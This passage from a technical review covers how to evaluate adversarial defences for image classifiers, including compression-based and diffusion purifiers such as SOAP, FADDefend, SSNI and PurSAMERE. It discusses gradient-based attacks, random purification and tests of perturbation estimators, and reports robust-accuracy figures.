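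A control experiment confirmed the problem by replacing the compressor's gradient with a random vector. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, accuracy was 78.9% with the real gradient and 79.2% with the random one, so the real gradient gave the attacker no useful information. Raising the bound to 16/255 also pointed to the problem, because Hyperprior still scored 77.8% under this attack, while every other compressor tested scored 1.3% or below.

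For CRDR, a compressor that can fill in realistic detail, the order was reversed, and the attack using exact gradients was stronger. It left 35.9% of images correctly classified, while the attack using the imitation left 47.6%. A tester therefore has to run both kinds of attack and count an image as robust only if it is still classified correctly under both.

Those CRDR figures come from attacks of only ten steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1% after ten steps, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic detail makes a compressor harder to attack, and CRDR kept more accuracy in its realistic setting than in its plain one, where accuracy was 7.7% after 400 steps. Part of that difference arises because accuracy on unattacked images was also higher in the realistic setting, at 62.0% compared with 46.1%. Placing the realistic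 version in front of eleven adversarially trained models reduced the accuracy of every one.

In their tests of ordinary JPEG compression, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker ignored the compression and 0.3% after 400 attack steps that used gradients through it. These results are relevant to FADDefend, whose original tests did not include an attack that used gradients through the compression.

### Random defences: one run or many

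A diffusion purifier adds fresh noise in each run, so the same attacked image may get the right label in one run and the wrong one in the next. Du and colleagues ran their attack three times on the same 60 images and classified each result after a single purification. Robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. When they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each image, the three figures were between 55.0% and 58.3%. They recommend 50 purifications for CIFAR-10, and save the attacked images so that they can run these purifications without repeating the attack.

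Averaging the outputs steadies the measurement, but it also changes the defence. The result an image gets in most runs, right or wrong, becomes almost certain. Averaging over 50 purifications instead of using one raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 88.8% to 93.3%, and its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 from 70.0% to 77.7%. A service that purifies each image once would get the lower figures. To measure such a service, a tester should still use many runs, but average the accuracy of the runs instead of the classifier's outputs.

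Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Some testers check the label after every attack step and count the attack as successful as soon as one run gives the wrong label. If the defence mislabels an image in 5% of runs whatever the attacker does, a tester who checks 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one error. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9% in its original evaluation. Du and colleagues re-checked the attacked images that DiffAttack's code produced, purifying each one 50 times, and measured an accuracy of 61.6%.

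An attacker who knows the random numbers in advance can target one particular run. Li, Liu and others showed that diffusion purifiers lose much of their robustness under stronger attacks of this general kind. In response, *PurSAMERE* introduced a deterministic purifier. It searches near the received image for a point that a denoising network can reconstruct well from noisy copies, and it uses the same noise samples every time. The attacker knows these samples, so the attack doesn't need expectation over transformation (EOT).

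PurSAMERE kept 69.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack that treated the purifier as the identity. The paper lists earlier results of between 5% and 39% for four diffusion purifiers whose randomness the attacker knew. PurSAMERE's clean accuracy was 85.7%, and a smaller correction budget raised that to 91.2% but reduced robust accuracy to 48.2%. The identity approximation failed badly on diffusion purifiers. Using 200 attack steps instead of 20 made little difference, but more steps do not correct a misleading gradient, so the 69.1% result still needs to be tested with exact gradients.

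Whether the attacker should know the random numbers depends on the deployment. Croce and colleagues normally kept them secret, but they also fixed the seed for the reverse attack to see how much it relied on randomness. Fixing the seed instead of drawing fresh random numbers lowered robust accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%.

### Extra tests for an estimator

All these checks treat a defence as a single system. If a defence first estimates the size of the attack, a tester also needs to know whether the estimate stays accurate under attack and whether it improves the correction.

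Gradients should pass through the estimator as well as the purifier. Let c(x′) be the estimate for a received input x′, and let P(x′, c) be the corrected input. The correction responds to a small change in x′ as

dP/dx′ = ∂P/∂x′ + (∂P/∂c)(∂c/∂x′)

An attack that recomputes the estimate at each step but treats it as a constant in the gradient leaves out the last term. The gradient then accounts for the mitigation currently applied, but not for how changing the input would change that mitigation. With SSNI's sigmoid rule at t* = 100, τ = 20 and zero bias, a one-unit change in score norm near the clean mean changes the noise level by 1.25 steps, so the missing term could matter.

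Exact differentiation does not help when the estimator makes a discrete choice. SOAP picks from a list of budgets, and FADDefend compares its estimate with a threshold. A tiny change to the input almost never changes either choice, so ∂c/∂x′ is zero nearly everywhere. SOAP's correction steps have the same problem because they use only the sign of a gradient. The tester has to replace such choices with smooth versions, as Su and Balogh did with a steep sigmoid for ATAC's threshold.

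The tester should also attack the estimate on purpose, in both directions:

maximise L(f(P(x + δ, c(x + δ))), y) + λc(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The objective rewards a low estimate when λ is negative and a high one when λ is positive. Unlike the objectives that Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues used, it includes the correction itself. If the defence has only a few treatments, the tester can look, for each one, for a perturbation that makes the defence select that treatment and also defeats it. An input counts as robust only if it survives every version of the attack.

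An attack aimed only at the estimate would not be enough to test these defences. Räber and colleagues tried an attack that maximised the compressor's distortion of the image without regard to the label. At 8/255, it left CRDR with 49.4% accuracy in its realistic setting, while PGD on the final label left it with 23.9%.

Because the defender doesn't know ε, the tester should fix all of the defence's settings once and then measure accuracy at several bounds, some smaller and some larger than those used for tuning. Robust accuracy should never rise with ε, and it should approach zero when ε is large enough to destroy the image. A defence with a fixed budget tuned at 8/255 should go through the same tests. If the estimator works, its advantage over the fixed-budget defence should be clearest at bounds other than 8/255.

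Some tests should use attacks that are not bounded by an ℓp norm. Wesego and Rooshenas used DiffBreak, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by how similar the image looks to the original. It reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, though they tested only 64 images. The result raises the question of what bound an estimator calibrated on ℓ∞ attacks would report for such a change.

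A defence can classify well for reasons unrelated to its estimate, so the tester should also compare the estimated perturbation size with the true size for each image. Besides PGD, this test needs minimum-norm attacks, which produce perturbations of varying size, and clean images, whose true perturbation size is zero. It also has to include the attacks aimed at the estimate, because an estimate that is accurate under ordinary PGD may be inaccurate under them.

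An evaluation should compare accuracy under the estimated budget with accuracy under the best single budget for all inputs, chosen on separate data, and under the oracle choice. A simple control is to shuffle the estimates, so that each image gets the budget estimated for another. This keeps the mix of budgets the same and removes only the match between budget and image. If accuracy does not fall, any benefit of the estimates comes only from varying the budget.

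Competing defences should also get the same computing time. SOAP purifies each image at eleven budgets, so a fair comparison could use a defence that purifies it eleven times at one budget, with different random crops, and averages the results. In the tests by Du and colleagues, averaging 50 purifications at a shared noise level raised DiffPure's clean accuracy by 4.5 points, more than the 3.6 points that SSNI gained on CIFAR-10. But the 50 purifications took far more computing time, since SSNI adds only about 14% to the running time there, so SSNI could still do better when computing time is equal.

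The table sets the original tests of SOAP, FADDefend and SSNI against this list.

| What to report | SOAP | FADDefend | SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the estimator | No, attacks on the static model | No, attacks on the undefended network | Noise level recomputed at each step, but the paper does not state whether gradients pass through it |
| Attacks aimed at the estimate | Partly, by changing the auxiliary loss without the correction in place | No | No |
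| Range of attack bounds | One per norm and dataset in the main results | Four, from 2 to 16 levels | One per norm and dataset |
| Estimated against true size | Average loss curves under ordinary PGD | Accuracy at different noise levels, under ordinary attacks | Score norm against ε for one batch |
| Best fixed strength | Zero budget only | Always mild, and a similar method that is always strong | The published shared level, not retuned |
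| Oracle choice | Yes | No | No |
| Equal cost | No | No, but running times given | No, but running times given |

SSNI would be the easiest of the three to test further. Its sigmoid rule is already smooth, apart from any rounding to whole steps, and a tester would only need to add the score norm to the existing attack's objective. SOAP would be much harder to test. The attack by Croce and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, and SOAP's inference takes 518 times as long as the static model's, so the forward runs alone take as long as about half a million ordinary classifications for each image.
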